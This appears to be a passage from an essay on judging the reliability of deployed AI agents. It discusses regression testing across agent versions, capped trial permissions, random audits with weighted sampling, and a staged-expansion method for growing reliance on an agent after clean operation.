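A new version of an agent raises a similar problem, because the track record belongs to the previous version. Developers often change an agent in response to its failures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make the agent worse overall. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks. A change fixes 4 of the 10 failures but makes the agent fail at 5 per cent of the tasks it used to get right, which is 4.5 tasks. The agent now does slightly worse, but developers who look only at the original 10 failures will see only the 4 fixes.

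Retesting only the failures can also show an improvement that didn't happen, because it selects the tasks on which the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success each time it attempts any of the tasks, and it fails ten of them. It will pass about nine of those ten on a second attempt even if it hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues require evidence on both tasks the agent previously failed and tasks it previously passed. They also require new reference data after each change they adopt, since the old results describe an agent that is no longer in use.

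Small losses can add up over many versions. If a rule allows each update to be up to one point worse than the version before it, ten updates could lower the success rate by ten points without breaking the rule. Lonkar therefore compares every update with a fixed earlier version on the abilities the organisation wants to protect.

### Trial permissions and random audits

An organisation can also let the agent start the new work while limiting the harm. If it allows the agent to issue refunds of up to $50 each and $1,000 a day for 30 days, it can lose at most $30,000 in refunds. Unlike a fresh test, this limit protects the organisation even if its estimate of the failure rate is completely wrong. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, since twenty copies with separate limits could lose $600,000.

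Lonkar includes a limited live trial of this kind after the fresh test, and warns that restoring the old version doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside the system. A spending cap also doesn't stop the agent from leaking a document or sending an insulting email. The trial is itself a selected record. An agent that handled only refunds below $50 may never have encountered people who try to obtain $5,000 by fraud, so a month without problems is weak evidence for removing the cap.

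Random audits are better for finding out what the agent is doing. The organisation draws a random sample of finished tasks, and auditors check each one thoroughly. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the auditors recognise failures. The organisation should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that nobody can take more care over the tasks that will be checked.

Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks a month and auditors check 100. They have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one failure in a month if the agent fails at 2 per cent of tasks, but only an 18 per cent chance if it fails at 0.2 per cent. Audits therefore work well for common mistakes but can miss a rare disaster for months, and they find it only after the harm is done.

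Auditors can check risky tasks more often, as long as they allow for this when estimating the failure rate. For example, they might check all 100 large refunds and 45 of the 900 small ones, and find 3 failures among the large refunds and 1 among the small. Each small refund checked represents 20 small refunds, so the estimated total is 23 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 2.3 per cent. Dividing the 4 failures by the 145 tasks checked would give 2.8 per cent.

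### Expanding in stages

A third approach is to let the agent do a little more each time it has worked without an incident. Bishop and colleagues calculated how fast this expansion can go. They were writing about self-driving vehicles, but the result applies to any system that handles separate tasks.

It starts with a judgement P, the probability before any live use that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If there is no fault, there will never be an incident. If there is one, the system causes an incident on each task with some unknown probability q. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is

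[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the worst forecast. A large q would probably have caused an incident already, and a tiny one would be unlikely to cause one in the next m tasks, so the worst value lies in between. With P at 90 per cent and 100 clean tasks, the worst case for the next 500 tasks is a q of about 1 in 270, so the chance of no incident is at least 94 per cent.

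The result depends on the ratio of new tasks to past ones. These are the values of P that an organisation needs:

| New tasks for each past clean task | P needed for 95% confidence in no incident | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |

If the organisation starts out 82 per cent sure that there is no fault and wants 95 per cent confidence at each stage, it can double the total number of tasks each time, going from 100 to more than 10,000 in seven stages. If it starts out only 50 per cent sure, it can add only a fifth each time and needs 26 stages to pass 10,000.

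The permitted number of tasks is used up sooner if the number of copies is growing. When P allows five new tasks for each past one, a year of clean operation supports five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about one year and five months if the fleet has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at the same rate. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, adding 10 vehicles a month straight after a two-year pilot cut the period covered to 10 months, while adding 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that kept it above 15 months.

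The method assumes that the system and its use don't change, that future tasks are drawn from the same mix as past ones, and that each task has the same chance of an incident, independent of the others. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict winter driving. They think these assumptions are realistic for a vehicle with a narrow job in a mine or factory, but much less realistic for ordinary cars that receive frequent updates.

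The assumption that there may be no fault is hard to accept for an agent built on a language model. Bishop and colleagues also doubt it for complex driving software that relies on machine learning, but suggest it is more plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for obstacles. The equivalent for an agent is a short program that blocks any refund above $50. An organisation could reasonably be 90 per cent sure that such a program works, and use the method to decide how widely to rely on it.

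A system may have a fault but probably fail very rarely. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, shows how much the remaining doubt matters in this case. Suppose assessors are 80 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 tasks. Because of the other 20 per cent, they need 1,000 tasks without a failure before they can put the risk of failure on the next one as low as 1 in 10,000. If they were instead 80 per cent sure of a failure rate of at most one in a million, their estimate of the risk in the early tasks would hardly improve.

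An organisation could easily choose a value of P to justify a decision it has already made. P also has to come from evidence other than the clean record. A manager who is 92 per cent sure of an agent because it has just completed 100 clean tasks can't include those tasks in n, because that would count them twice.

A single incident reduces confidence to zero under this method. Bishop and colleagues defend this for the early stages, when an acceptably safe vehicle should have no accidents, but say the method becomes inadequate later, when even a safe vehicle will have some accidents. For agents, the method therefore suits rare, serious incidents but not everyday mistakes.

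Model updates are probably the greatest practical obstacle. An organisation can keep counting the old version's clean tasks only if it can show that the new version is no more dangerous. Otherwise the count restarts at zero, and an agent whose supplier changes the model every month may return to the smallest stage before it qualifies for the largest. Where the supplier allows it, the organisation can keep using the old version until the new one passes a fresh test.
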